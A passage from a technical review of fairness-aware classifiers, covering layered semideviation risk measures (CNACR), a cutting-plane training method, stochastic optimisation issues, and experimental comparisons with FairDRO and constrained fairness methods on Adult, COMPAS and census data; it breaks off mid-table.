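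One could instead apply a single semideviation to all four cells, but layers are more flexible because they separate the comparison between groups from the comparison between classes. A lender may want to penalise a gap between men and women among good borrowers, but not mind much if good borrowers are harder to recognise than bad ones. With a single semideviation, one $\kappa$ would set the penalty for both gaps.

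### Why the layers remain coherent

Dentcheva and Tian prove that stacking coherent measures gives a coherent measure. Convexity takes some care to prove. When two lists of individual losses are mixed in some proportion, each cell's risk is at most the same mixture of its two original risks, because the inner measures are convex. The middle measure is monotone, so replacing the cell risks with these upper bounds cannot lower the class risk. It is also convex, so the class risk at the upper bounds is at most the mixture of the two original class risks. The same argument extends the result from classes to the total.

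The other axioms carry over. If no individual loss falls, no cell risk falls, so no class risk falls, nor does the total. Adding a constant to every loss adds it to every cell risk, every class risk and the total, and multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies them all by that number. Each $\kappa$ can therefore take any value from 0 to 1 independently of the others. The classes need not use the same measure, although Dentcheva and Tian think that a common one makes fairness easier to achieve.

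### Intersectional groups

A classifier can treat men and women alike, and treat two races alike, and still do badly by women of one race. Suppose four equally large groups have these risks within a class:

| | Race 1 | Race 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Women | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The semideviation is zero across the sexes and across the races, but 0.05 across the four combinations. Kearns and colleagues named this pattern fairness gerrymandering in 2018. Dentcheva and Tian address it by treating every combination as a separate group. In one experiment, they crossed two sexes with five racial categories, which gave ten groups and, with two classes, twenty cells.

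The construction needs no change for this, but the cells get small. In a training sample of 20,000, the size used in that experiment, suppose the positive class has 8,000 people and 80 of them (1%) belong to one group. If the group's true error rate is 20%, its measured rate has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. The order-1 middle penalty can raise the group's weight within the class to at most 1.99%, so the group's errors have little influence on training even when the penalty is at full strength. A higher order would help, but the model would also fit more of the noise.

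A designer can also combine several comparisons. Dentcheva and Tian note that averages of coherent measures are coherent, so a class's risk could be the average of three semideviation objectives: one across sexes, one across races and one across combinations of the two. This would penalise gaps between large groups more while still taking small groups into account.

### The hinge loss with several classes

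CNACR gives every class a linear score, $\psi_i(x)=\langle v^i,x\rangle-\gamma_i$, and predicts the class with the highest score. The weights $v^i$ and offsets $\gamma_i$ are the parameters to be learned, written together as $\theta$. For the loss, Dentcheva and Tian use a method that Crammer and Singer published in 2001. A case $x$ from class $i$ has a loss $z$ that must satisfy

$$z\ge \psi_j(x)-\psi_i(x)+1\ \text{ for every other class } j,\qquad z\ge 0 .$$

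Training pushes $z$ down to the smallest value these constraints allow, which is

$$z=\max\Bigl(0,\;1+\max_{j\ne i}\psi_j(x)-\psi_i(x)\Bigr).$$

So the loss is zero only if the true class beats every rival by at least 1. If three classes have scores of 2.0, 1.4 and 0.5 and the first is correct, the loss is 0.4. If the second is correct, it is 1.6. With two classes, this is the ordinary hinge loss with $f=\psi_+-\psi_-$. (The 2026 paper prints the difference between the scores the wrong way round, which would penalise correct classifications. Anyone implementing the method should copy the constraint from the 2025 paper.)

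The training problem is convex because each loss is convex in the parameters and the layers are convex and monotone. Adding a small term, $\sigma\sum_i\|v^i\|^2$, keeps the weights from growing without limit.

### The cutting-plane method

A general-purpose solver could handle this problem directly, with one variable for each person's loss and a constraint for each rival class. This gets slow with large datasets. Dentcheva and Tian instead approximate the objective from below, using the fact that a tangent to a convex function never lies above the function. Each tangent gives a linear lower bound, or cut, and enough of them trace the function closely near its minimum. The variables $r_{c,s}$, $q_c$ and $\alpha$ stand for the approximate risk of a cell, a class and the whole system. Round $k$, which starts from trial parameters $\theta_k$, goes as follows:

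1. Compute every person's loss, and from these each cell's risk $R_{c,s}$ and its subgradient $g_{c,s}$, the slope of that risk in every parameter.
2. Work out the class risks and the total. Record the weights $\zeta_{c,s}$ that the middle layer gives to the groups and the weights $\mu_c$ that the outer layer gives to the classes. These are the effective weights at $\theta_k$.
3. Add a lower bound for each cell, each class and the total:

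$$r_{c,s}\ge R_{c,s}+\langle g_{c,s},\theta-\theta_k\rangle,\qquad q_c\ge\sum_s\zeta_{c,s}\,r_{c,s},\qquad \alpha\ge\sum_c\mu_c\,q_c .$$

4. Compare the total at $\theta_k$ with the best total so far. If the trial achieves at least a set fraction $\delta$ of the improvement that the previous round predicted, make $\theta_k$ the new centre $w$. If not, leave the centre where it is and keep only the new bounds.
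5. Solve the master problem, which minimises the approximation while staying near the centre:

$$\min_{\theta,r,q,\alpha}\ \alpha+\sigma\sum_i\|v^i\|^2+\beta\,\|\theta-w\|^2\quad\text{subject to all the bounds.}$$

6. Stop if the predicted total $\alpha$ equals the best actual total. Otherwise, drop the bounds that did not influence the solution and start the next round from the new $\theta$.

Step 1 needs no solver. If a case has a positive loss, the slope of the loss is $-x$ with respect to the weights of its own class and $+x$ with respect to those of the highest-scoring rival. If a case has zero loss, its slope can be taken as zero. The cell's subgradient is the weighted average of these slopes, with the weights that the inner measure gives to individuals.

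Step 3 again relies on monotonicity, because lower bounds on the cells imply a lower bound on the class only if no cell has a negative weight. With negative weights, which FairDRO allows, underestimating one cell's risk could mean overestimating the total, and the bounds might exclude the best classifier.

As printed, the comparison in step 4 uses only the risk and omits the term with $\sigma$. The method would then reject an update that slightly increases the risk but makes the weights much smaller, even if the update lowers the full objective. Including the term in both the comparison and the stopping rule fixes this.

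#### A small example

Suppose the only trainable parameter is an amount $t$ added to every score $f$. Half of the people are in the + class. Of these, 80% are in group 1 and score 0.5, and 20% are in group 2 and score −0.5. Everyone in the − class scores −0.8. Take $\kappa_{\text{mid}}=1$, $\kappa_{\text{out}}=0.5$, $\beta=0.5$ and $\sigma=0$. The inner penalty is zero because everyone within a cell has the same loss.

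At $t=0$, the hinge losses are 0.5 for group 1, 1.5 for group 2 and 0.2 for the − class. The middle layer gives group 2 a weight of 0.36 instead of 0.20, so the + class has a risk of 0.64 × 0.5 + 0.36 × 1.5 = 0.86. The + class is worse off, so the outer layer raises its weight from 0.5 to 0.625. The total is 0.625 × 0.86 + 0.375 × 0.2 = 0.6125.

Raising $t$ by one unit would lower both losses in the + class by 1 and raise the loss in the − class by 1. The new bounds are therefore

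$$r_{+,1}\ge 0.5-t,\quad r_{+,2}\ge 1.5-t,\quad r_-\ge 0.2+t,$$

$$q_+\ge 0.64\,r_{+,1}+0.36\,r_{+,2},\quad q_-\ge r_-,\quad \alpha\ge 0.625\,q_++0.375\,q_- .$$

Together they give $\alpha\ge 0.6125-0.25t$. The master problem adds $0.5t^2$ for the distance from the centre, and the sum is smallest at $t=0.25$, where the predicted total is 0.55. Recomputing the losses there gives an actual total of 0.55, so the method accepts the step. The remaining rounds are short:

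| Round | Trial $t$ | Predicted total | Actual total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none | 0.6125 | Starting centre |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5500 | 0.5500 | Accept |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.4875 | 0.5725 | Reject, keep the new bounds |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.5300 | 0.5300 | Accept, and stop after the next master problem |

In round 3, the step was so large that the − class became the worse-off one. The existing bounds still gave the + class the larger weight, so the prediction was too low. The failed trial provided the missing bound, $\alpha\ge 0.375\,q_++0.625\,q_-$, and solving the next master problem gave the minimum, where both classes have a risk of 0.53.

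With the plain outer average of the 2025 version, every $t$ from −0.2 to 0.5 would give the same total of 0.53. The second semideviation selects the value at which the two classes are level. It does not reduce the gap between the groups, which stays at 1 from $t=0$ to $t=0.5$ because changing a common offset shifts both groups' losses equally. Only the weights $v^i$ could narrow that gap.

#### Convergence and cost

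Dentcheva and Tian prove that the successive centres converge to an optimal classifier and that the predicted totals converge to the optimal risk. They do this by checking the conditions of a 1986 theorem by Ruszczyński on a similar method. The three-level version, with its extra bounds for groups, relies on the same theorem.

The master problem stays small because it doesn't include individual losses. With $N$ classes, $n$ features and no groups, it has $1+N(n+2)$ variables: the $N(n+1)$ parameters, one approximate risk per class, and $\alpha$. At the solution, at most as many bounds as variables need to be active, and the method drops the rest. The next round adds one bound per class, so Dentcheva and Tian put the limit at $1+N(n+3)$ constraints. Counting the new bound on the total adds one more.

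With two classes, 100 features and 14,000 training cases, the direct formulation has 14,204 variables and 28,002 constraints, whereas the master problem has 205 variables and about 205 constraints. The master problem would stay the same size with a million cases, and adding ten groups would bring it to only 225 variables.

The data matter only in step 1, where the computation grows in proportion to the number of cases. The linear-cost theorem establishes this for a single round. The convergence theorem does not cover how many rounds training will take, and that number could also depend on the data.

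Dentcheva and Tian also derive a kernel version, which replaces the inner products between feature vectors with a similarity function and so allows curved boundaries between classes. It was much more accurate than linear scores on a dataset of electrical faults that no linear classifier could separate, but they did not test it for fairness. The kernel problem has a variable for every training case and rival class, so it loses the advantage of a small master problem.

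### What changes with neural networks

A neural network's losses are not convex in its parameters, so a tangent can lie above the function at other points, and a single cut might exclude the best classifier. Networks are therefore trained by stochastic gradient descent, which takes many small steps, each based on a small random sample of the data called a mini-batch.

At order 1, a training step on the entire dataset would still be an ordinary step on data reweighted with the effective weights. At a kink, a method can choose any weights between those on the two sides. The more serious problem is that the effective weights depend on the group risks and on their average $\mu$, which appears inside the positive part, $\max(0,R_s-\mu)$. Going through the entire dataset before every small step is impractical, and a mini-batch gives only noisy estimates of these quantities.

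#### Why small batches overstate the spread

Suppose two equally large groups both have a true error rate of 20%, so the true semideviation is zero. A batch contains one person from each group. With a probability of 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, the classifier gets one of them right and the other wrong, and the measured gap is 1. The order-1 semideviation is a quarter of the gap, so its average over many batches is 0.08. The noise cannot cancel out, because the semideviation is never negative. Larger batches reduce the problem slowly:

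| People per group in the batch | Average measured semideviation (true value 0) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.080 |
| 10 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 |

An unfair classifier with error rates of 10% and 30% has a true semideviation of 0.05. With one person per group, its average measured value is 0.085, hardly more than the fair classifier's 0.080. The penalty then mostly measures the spread among individuals and barely distinguishes the two classifiers. With ten people per group, the unfair classifier's average is about 0.055, close to the true value, so most of the remaining distortion affects classifiers whose groups are already nearly equal.

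The same happens with any convex score, since the average score of noisy risks is at least the score of the average risks. *Metrizing Fairness* (Rychener, Taskesen and Kuhn, 2022) proves that its penalty, a distance between the groups' predictions, has this bias, and concludes that removing it seems to require batches of random size. *fairret* (2023), a framework for adding fairness penalties to networks, leaves the bias uncorrected and warns that batches that are too small approximate the group statistics poorly.

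Group risks are harder to estimate from random batches when groups are small. A random batch of 64 people has no one from a 5% group about 4% of the time. If a quarter of that group is in the positive class, 45% of batches contain no positive case from it, so they can't be used to estimate its true positive rate. Drawing a fixed number of people from every combination of group and class avoids this problem, provided the objective still uses the intended group weights.

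Measuring fairness after training is subject to the same bias. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) finds it particularly large for small intersectional groups, and points out that dropping those groups may marginalise them further. Slides in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) correct the bias in the variance of the group risks by subtracting the average squared standard error of the group estimates. No equally simple subtraction works for the semideviation, because its bias depends on how close each group is to the average.

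### Stochastic methods for the semideviation

Most remedies replace the risk measured in a single batch with a running estimate $u_s$ for each group. After every batch, they move $u_s$ a fraction $\rho$ of the way towards the group's average loss in that batch, compute the effective weights from the updated estimates, and use them to weight the gradients from the current batch. With $\rho=0.1$ and a classifier that hardly changes, averaging cuts the variance of the estimates to 1/19 of its value for one batch. Running estimates from batches with ten people per group then have the same variance as single-batch estimates with 190 per group, and the false semideviation in the table falls from 0.035 to about 0.008. FairDRO's full passes over the data give less noisy estimates, but these can be a whole pass out of date.

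The first methods minimised the semideviation of individual losses. Kalogerias and Powell (2018), in *Recursive Optimization of Convex Risk Measures*, proposed one for convex problems. Gürbüzbalaban, Ruszczyński and Zhu (2020), in *A Stochastic Subgradient Method for Distributionally Robust Non-Convex Learning*, extended the approach to losses that are neither convex nor smooth, including those of networks with ReLU units, which are not differentiable at zero. These methods need only one running estimate, $u$, of the average loss, because they take the semideviation across individuals.

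At each step, their method draws one person at random. If the person's loss is below $u$, the method uses the gradient of that loss as the step's estimate. If the loss is above $u$, the method multiplies the gradient by $1+\kappa$, draws a second person, and subtracts $\kappa$ times the gradient of that person's loss. The subtraction accounts for the average inside the positive part, because everyone's excess over the average shrinks when the average rises. Averaged over many draws, these estimates give each person the effective weight derived in "The penalty on above-average group risk". The method then smooths the estimates over time and takes a small step.

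Each step needs at most two gradient evaluations, compared with one in ordinary training. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues prove that the method converges with probability one to stationary points, where no small change in the parameters improves the objective to first order. In a non-convex problem, such a point need not be a minimum. Monotonicity concerns only how the objective ranks classifiers, so it does not guarantee that training finds a better one.

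A semideviation across groups requires a running estimate of each group's risk, because one person's loss gives little information about it. CNACR requires a running estimate for every cell and, with an inner semideviation, has averages inside positive parts at several levels. The semideviation method above adapts the multi-level approach that Ruszczyński (2020) developed in *A Stochastic Subgradient Method for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Multi-Level Composition Optimization*.

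#### Estimates that lag behind

A running estimate is partly out of date, because it averages the losses of earlier versions of the classifier. *Projection-Free Multi-level Algorithms for Stochastic Constrained Compositional Optimization* (2026) bounds the average squared error of such estimates by a multiple of

$$\frac{\eta^2D^2}{\alpha^2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{B},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $D$ the diameter of the permitted parameter set, $\alpha$ the fraction by which each batch updates the estimate (called $\rho$ above), $\sigma^2$ the sampling variance and $B$ the batch size. The first term is the lag. It grows when the classifier moves quickly or the estimate updates slowly.

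To reduce the lag, the method can use the slopes of the group risks, which it already computes, to predict roughly how much its last step changed each risk. It then adds that change to the old estimate before mixing in the new batch. *Stochastic Compositional Optimization via Hybrid Momentum Frank–Wolfe* (Chayti and Fakhouri, 2026) uses this correction in a method for any convex function of a list of average losses, including functions with kinks, as long as the function cannot change too steeply. The paper's examples are the worst-group risk and CVaR, but the semideviation objective across groups also meets these conditions.

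The method resembles the master problem of CNACR. It replaces each group's risk with a linear model, leaves the penalty exact, minimises the result over a bounded convex set, and then moves the parameters only part of the way to the minimiser. Because it discards the linear models after each step instead of collecting them as lower bounds, it can also handle non-convex losses. After $K$ steps, the expected distance from the optimal value is of order $K^{-1/3}$ in convex problems with a monotone objective, so halving the error takes about eight times as many steps. For non-convex problems, a measure of distance from stationarity shrinks as $K^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes sixteen times as many steps.

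Chayti and Fakhouri tested the method on predicting film ratings, with users divided into seven age groups. Across two datasets and two objectives, every version that used running estimates had a lower worst-group loss on test data than the two versions that used raw batch values. This supports using running estimates, but the test problems were convex, and the theory requires smooth losses, which excludes ReLU networks.

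#### Several layers at once

Errors in the estimates can build up with each added layer. An early method by Yang and colleagues (2019) needed on the order of $\epsilon^{-(7+T)/2}$ samples to bring the gradient below a size $\epsilon$ with $T$ nested functions, or $\epsilon^{-5}$ with three. The newest result is in *Optimal Momentum Methods for Stochastic Multilevel Compositional Optimization* (Jiang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which proves that a method that keeps a running estimate at every level needs only on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ samples at any fixed depth, although the constant still grows with the number of levels. Ordinary training without nesting has the same rate, and no method can improve on it under the same assumptions. The first version of the method needs batches that grow with the length of training. A second version avoids this by correcting for the lag in the running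 estimates and capping their size.

Jiang and colleagues assume that every level is smooth, so one would first have to smooth the kink in the semideviation. A common replacement for $\max(0,a)$ is $\tau\ln(1+e^{a/\tau})$, which is almost the same unless $a$ is within a few multiples of $\tau$ of zero. At order 1 this keeps the objective convex and monotone for $\kappa$ up to 1, since the slope of the replacement always lies between 0 and 1. The objective is no longer positively homogeneous, and equal group risks now carry a penalty of $0.69\,\kappa\tau$, which is at most 0.007 when $\tau=0.01$. However, the effective weights change gradually when the risks of two groups swap order, so training is less likely to oscillate between them.

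With dozens of intersectional groups, even sampling from every group at each step takes a lot of computation. This can be avoided at order 1, because the penalty is a sum with one term per group, $\pi_s\max(0,R_s-\mu)$. *Stochastic Momentum Methods for Non-smooth Non-Convex Finite-Sum Coupled Compositional Optimization* (2025) treats objectives of this general form by sampling only some of the terms at each step and correcting the running estimates for the change in the classifier. Higher-order penalties can't be split into one term per group, because the $q$-th root applies to all the groups together.

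## Accuracy cost compared with fairness constraints

A tight fairness constraint usually costs more accuracy than a loose one, and a strong penalty costs more than a weak one. In a convex problem, each tolerance corresponds to a penalty strength. Write $V(\epsilon)$ for the lowest average risk among classifiers whose spread $D$ is at most $\epsilon$. The Lagrange multiplier of the constraint is the rate at which this minimum rises as the tolerance shrinks:

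$$\lambda(\epsilon)=-V'(\epsilon).$$

This multiplier is the matching penalty strength. Removing one more point of spread raises average risk by this many points.

### What the limit on $\kappa$ rules out

Minimising the semideviation objective raises average risk by at most $\kappa$ points for each point of semideviation removed, and $\kappa$ is at most 1, whereas a constraint sets no limit on this increase. With two groups and order 1, a one-point gap between the group risks is only $\pi_1\pi_2$ points of semideviation, so for a 90/10 split the penalty raises average risk by at most 0.09 points to close the gap by a point.

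Take the 90/10 split again, and suppose the best achievable pairs of group risks form a convex curve. Start where the two risks are equal. Moving a little way along the curve lowers the small group's risk by $d$ and raises the large group's by $td$. The small group is now better off, so at $\kappa=1$ its effective weight is 0.01 and the objective changes by $-0.01d+0.99td$. In the other direction the small group is worse off, its weight is 0.19, and the change is $0.19d-0.81td$. The equal-risk point is optimal only if neither change is negative, which requires

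$$\tfrac{1}{99}\le t\le\tfrac{19}{81}.$$

The same point minimises a fixed weighted sum of the two risks, $wR_{\text{small}}+(1-w)R_{\text{large}}$, with $w/(1-w)=t$. This $w$ is the point's supporting weight, and the condition requires it to lie between 0.01 and 0.19.

For example, let the curve be $R_{\text{large}}=0.10+(0.30-R_{\text{small}})^2$. The order-1 penalty at full strength halves the gap and then stops:

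| What training minimises | Small group's risk | Large group's risk | Gap | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.244 | 0.103 | 0.141 | 0.1172 |
| Order-1 objective, $\kappa=1$ | 0.183 | 0.114 | 0.069 | 0.1207 |
| Average risk with zero gap required | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0 | 0.1292 |

Closing the first half of the gap raises average risk by about 0.3 points, and closing the second half raises it by about 0.9. The equal-risk point has a supporting weight of 0.255, so reaching it at order 1 would require a $\kappa$ of about 1.7. Order 2 reaches it with any $\kappa$ from about 0.54 to 1, because the small group's weight can then reach 38.5%. This part of the frontier is therefore unreachable only at low orders.

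No order helps with the running example of classifiers A, B and C. Their gaps are 0.20, 0.07 and 0, so a zero-gap constraint leaves only C, which levels down compared with B. Choosing between A and B at random would not close the gap, since the small group is worse off than the large group under both. The constraint raises average risk by 6.3 points compared with B. An order-1 penalty would select C only for $\kappa$ above 10, where the large group's effective weight is negative. Constraints can thus select two kinds of classifier that the order-1 penalty cannot: some that help the small group but greatly increase the large group's risk, and some that level down.

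### The constrained methods

Most of the experiments compare a risk-based method with one or more of the following.

*Covariance constraints*, introduced by Zafar and colleagues, limit the covariance between group membership and the signed distance $f(x)$ from the decision boundary. For two groups, this covariance is $\pi_1\pi_2$ times the difference between the groups' average distances. The order-1 penalty has the same factor, but applies it to losses instead of distances. Because of this factor, a fixed limit on the covariance again gives a smaller minority weaker protection.

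*Fair empirical risk minimisation*, the method of Donini and colleagues, compares the groups' average scores among truly positive cases only. With a linear classifier, requiring these averages to be equal adds a single linear equation, which says that the weight vector must be at right angles to the difference between the two groups' average feature vectors. According to Dentcheva and Tian, the method is defined for two groups only.

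The *reductions* approach of Agarwal and colleagues treats the Lagrangian as a game. One player trains a classifier on reweighted data, and the other raises the penalty on any constraint that the classifier violates. Xian and Zhao (2024) explain in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* that the algorithm looks for an equilibrium and returns a randomised collection of classifiers. Jung and colleagues object that the repeated full training takes a lot of computation. They also test the related proxy-Lagrangian method of Cotter and colleagues, which trains the classifier on a surrogate loss but sets the penalty weights from actual error counts.

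*HDRFC* adds fairness constraints to training against an adversary that can shift the training distribution by a limited Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far. Dentcheva and Tian chose it as a baseline because it is designed for both fairness and resistance to corrupted data.

### CVaR and FairDRO against constraints

The earliest comparison tested CVaR, not the semideviation. Williamson and Menon trained linear classifiers with a squared hinge loss on the Adult dataset and compared men and women. They used 100 random 80/20 train-test splits. As they increased the weight on the worse-off group, balanced error rose and the gap in true positive rates fell. They judged the results competitive with fair empirical risk minimisation, but the plot comparing the two methods shows a single split, and they call for more extensive experiments.

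Jung and colleagues tested FairDRO much more extensively, using logistic regression on Adult and COMPAS, an image network on the face photographs in UTKFace and CelebA, and a pre-trained language model on CivilComments. The UTKFace task is to sort faces into three age ranges, with four ethnic groups. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, with men and women as the groups. For each method, they searched many settings and reported the one with the smallest gap among those that kept at least 95% of the accuracy of ordinary training. The table gives balanced accuracy and the gap between groups within a class, both in percent and averaged over four runs. Jung and colleagues converted the covariance method into a penalty, so it appears in that form here.

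| Dataset | Ordinary training | FairDRO | Covariance | Reductions | Proxy-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 82.0 / 6.8 | 79.2 / 2.0 | 78.7 / 5.1 | 80.6 / 6.0 | 79.5 / 2.6 |
| COMPAS | 63.3 / 14.5 | 62.0 / 5.2 | 60.3 / 7.6 | 60.7 / 7.5 | 62.0 / 6.7 |
| UTKFace | 78.8 / 19.4 | 79.5 / 14.3 | n/a | n/a | 78.7 / 16.4 |
| CivilComments | 78.1 / 12.2 | 77.7 / 7.1 | 76.4 / 12.2 | 76.4 / 9.5 | 78.0 / 10.4 |
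| CelebA | 85.8 / 14.2 | 88.0 / 2.6 | 90.1 / 7.6 | n/a | 83.2 / 1.5 |

FairDRO has a smaller gap than every constrained method except the proxy-Lagrangian on CelebA, and that method is nearly five points less accurate there. Compared with ordinary training, FairDRO loses between 0.5 and 2.7 points of accuracy on three datasets and gains some on the other two. On Adult, its gap is only slightly smaller than the proxy-Lagrangian's, at 1.99 against 2.55, each with a standard deviation of about 0.4. Every method, including ordinary training, gave equal weight to each combination of class and group, so the differences are not a side effect of rebalancing the classes.

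#### What negative weights buy

FairDRO can reach small gaps partly because it allows negative group weights. Jung and colleagues also tested a version that forbids them, which makes the objective monotone. The table also shows accuracy on the worst combination of class and group.

| Dataset | Non-negative weights | Negative weights allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 81.5 / 5.8 / 77.4 | 79.2 / 2.0 / 75.6 |
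| COMPAS | 62.3 / 6.4 / 53.9 | 62.0 / 5.2 / 53.9 |
| UTKFace | 78.4 / 13.8 / 66.5 | 79.5 / 14.3 / 65.8 |
| CivilComments | 78.6 / 7.9 / 67.2 | 77.7 / 7.1 / 62.9 |

On Adult, the monotone version stops at a gap of 5.8 points, much as the theory predicts. Negative weights reduce the gap to 2.0 points but also lower the worst accuracy to 75.6%, below the 76.9% of ordinary training. On CivilComments, negative weights reduce the gap by less than a point and the worst accuracy by more than four points. The paper does not report each group's accuracy in this comparison, so some groups may have gained, but a smaller gap with lower average and worst accuracy is what levelling down would produce. On UTKFace, negative weights raise average accuracy by about a point, but the gap and the worst accuracy both get slightly worse.

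#### A close relative of the order-1 penalty

Jung and colleagues also tested a simplified version of FairDRO that is closer to penalising above-average group risk than FairDRO itself. It adds the gap in cross-entropy between groups, averaged over the classes, to the average loss. With two equally weighted groups, the order-1 semideviation is a quarter of the gap, so on Adult and COMPAS the added term is equivalent to the order-1 penalty within each class, although its strength was not restricted to the monotone range.

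The semideviation penalty reached an accuracy of 80.5% and a gap of 4.9 points on Adult, and 62.2% and 8.6 points on COMPAS. On Adult, it was more accurate than the covariance method and had a smaller gap, but its gap was much larger than the proxy-Lagrangian's. On COMPAS, it was more accurate than all three constrained methods but had a wider gap than any of them. In these tests, run by a team with no stake in the semideviation, the penalty did not stand out from the constrained methods. Training used mini-batches, which overstate the spread between groups, so a better algorithm might have achieved better results with the same objective.

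### CNACR on drug use

The first fairness test of CNACR, which penalises gaps between groups within each class, used the Drug Consumption dataset of 1,885 people. Dentcheva and Tian predicted from demographic data and personality scores whether a person had used a drug in the last year. To imitate unreliable records, they flipped the recorded gender of 20% of the people outside the test set. They then chose, for each method, the settings with the best F1 score among those with an EO-ratio of at least 0.90 on validation data. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cases assigned to a class that belong there) and the true positive rate for that class. The results are averages over 20 runs, with standard deviations:

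| Method | F1 | EO-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CNACR | 0.810 ± 0.016 | 0.896 ± 0.061 |
| HDRFC | 0.793 ± 0.021 | 0.869 ± 0.060 |
| Plain SVM | 0.815 ± 0.013 | 0.788 ± 0.050 |

CNACR's EO-ratio is about 11 points higher than the SVM's, and its F1 is half a point lower. Its lead over HDRFC is more certain on F1 than on EO-ratio. If the runs were independent, the standard error would be about 0.019 for the 0.027 difference in EO-ratio and about 0.006 for the 0.017 difference in F1.

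Both methods fall short of the 0.90 target on average, perhaps partly because the validation data also contained flipped group labels. If two equally large groups have true positive rates of 90% and 70%, flipping a fifth of the group labels changes the recorded rates to 86% and 74%, which raises the measured EO-ratio from 0.78 to 0.86. Choosing settings on such data favours classifiers that only appear to meet the target.

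### CNACR on Adult with wrong group labels

The 2026 tests are larger. Dentcheva and Tian drew 20,000 people from Adult in each of 100 runs, trained on 70% and tested on the other 30%, and repeated the experiment with 20% of the group labels in the training set changed at random. All the methods use linear classifiers. CNACR's penalty settings were fixed at $\kappa_{\text{in}}=0.1$ within cells, $\kappa_{\text{mid}}=1$ across groups and $\kappa_{\text{out}}=0.5$ across classes. For the other methods, the paper reports the best of several settings but not the criterion for choosing it. Each method thus appears at one point on its trade-off curve, and another setting might have given more fairness or more accuracy.

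#### Two more measures of fairness

Because the EO-ratio uses only the two extreme groups, Dentcheva and Tian add the Gini coefficient of the groups' true positive rates. They give no formula, but their figures fit the version that weights each group by its share $\pi_s$ of the positive class:

$$G=\frac{\sum_{s<t}\pi_s\pi_t\,|\mathrm{TPR}_s-\mathrm{TPR}_t|}{\sum_s\pi_s\,\mathrm{TPR}_s}.$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all the rates are equal. With two groups, its numerator equals the order-1 semideviation of the error rates in the positive class, so the coefficient comes close to measuring what CNACR minimises.

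The other addition is Pearson's chi-squared test. Among people of one true class, let $O_{ks}$ be the number in group $s$ whom the classifier assigns to class $k$. If predictions did not depend on the group, the expected number would be $E_{ks}=R_kn_s/n$, where $R_k$ is the total assigned to class $k$, $n_s$ is the size of the group and $n$ is the number of people. The statistic is

$$\chi^2=\sum_{k,s}\frac{(O_{ks}-E_{ks})^2}{E_{ks}},$$

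and a large value counts as evidence of unequal treatment. At the 5% level, the test rejects equality for about one in twenty perfectly fair classifiers. Suppose the classifier finds 600 of 1,000 positive men and 100 of 200 positive women. The statistic is 6.9, well above the threshold of 3.84. With a tenth as many people and the same rates it is 0.69, and the test finds nothing. A pass on a small sample is therefore weak evidence of fairness.

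#### Results by sex and race

With sex as the sensitive attribute:

| Group labels | Measure | SVM | CNACR | Covariance | Fair ERM | Reductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | EO-ratio | 0.833 | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.927 | 0.939 |
| Correct | Gini | 0.0219 | 0.0062 | 0.0069 | 0.0095 | 0.0080 |
| Correct | Tests rejecting equality | 76% | 8% | 6% | 20% | 12% |
| 20% wrong | EO-ratio | 0.833 | 0.946 | 0.947 | 0.905 | 0.903 |
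| 20% wrong | Gini | 0.0219 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 | 0.0124 | 0.0127 |
| 20% wrong | Tests rejecting equality | 76% | 13% | 8% | 33% | 33% |
| 20% wrong | F1 | 0.781 | 0.787 | 0.775 | 0.780 | 0.779 |

CNACR and the covariance constraint tie on the EO-ratio and the Gini coefficient, but CNACR has the higher F1. With race as the attribute (White, Black and Other), CNACR raises the EO-ratio from the SVM's 0.743 to 0.876 with correct labels and 0.874 with wrong ones. Its F1 is 0.789 in both cases, compared with 0.781 for the SVM and 0.780 for the covariance constraint. Its EO-ratio is 0.0175 higher than the covariance constraint's, a difference that Dentcheva and Tian find statistically significant. They suggest that CNACR's advantage grows with the number of groups.

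CNACR compares less favourably on the chi-squared test. The covariance constraint has fewer rejections in three of the four experiments on Adult, the exception being race with correct labels, where it has 12% against CNACR's 10%. The reported p-values also understate the uncertainty about a new population, because the paired t-test treats the runs as independent. Each run draws 20,000 of the same 48,842 people, so any two runs share about 41% of their data.

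A short calculation suggests why wrong group labels hurt the methods to different degrees. If the two groups are coded as 0 and 1, flipping a random 20% of the codes multiplies the covariance between group and loss by $1-2\times0.2=0.6$, whatever the sizes of the groups. The order-1 penalty for two groups is the absolute value of this covariance, so the flips have the same effect as cutting $\kappa$ from 1 to 0.6. They don't change a requirement of zero covariance, apart from sampling noise.

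The flips loosen a tolerance on the gap itself more. Women make up about 15% of the high earners in Adult. After the flips, only 41% of the high earners recorded as women are actually women, and the recorded gap between the sexes is about 37% of the true gap. A method that keeps the recorded gap below a fixed tolerance therefore permits a true gap almost three times that tolerance.

### From California to seven other states

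ACSPublicCoverage is a census dataset in which the task is to predict whether a person has public health insurance. Dentcheva and Tian trained each classifier on 20,000 people from California and tested it on 5,000 new people from California and from each of seven other states. They repeated this 100 times and compared the sexes, five racial groups and the ten combinations of sex and race. The averages over all eight states are:

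| Groups | Method | EO-ratio | Gini | F1 | Tests rejecting equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex (2) | SVM | 0.951 | 0.0128 | 0.670 | 6.5% |
| | CNACR | 0.967 | 0.0084 | 0.668 | 4.9% |
| | Covariance | 0.950 | 0.0130 | 0.669 | 6.0% |
| | Reductions | 0.951 | 0.0128 | 0.669 | 7.1% |
| Race (5) | SVM | 0.747 | 0.0258 | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| | CNACR | 0.819 | 0.0174 | 0.669 | 7.4% |
| | Covariance | 0.753 | 0.0250 | 0.669 | 9.5% |
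| | Reductions | 0.737 | 0.0276 | 0.669 | 14.9% |
| Sex and race (10) | SVM | 0.565 | 0.0420 | 0.670 | 8.0% |
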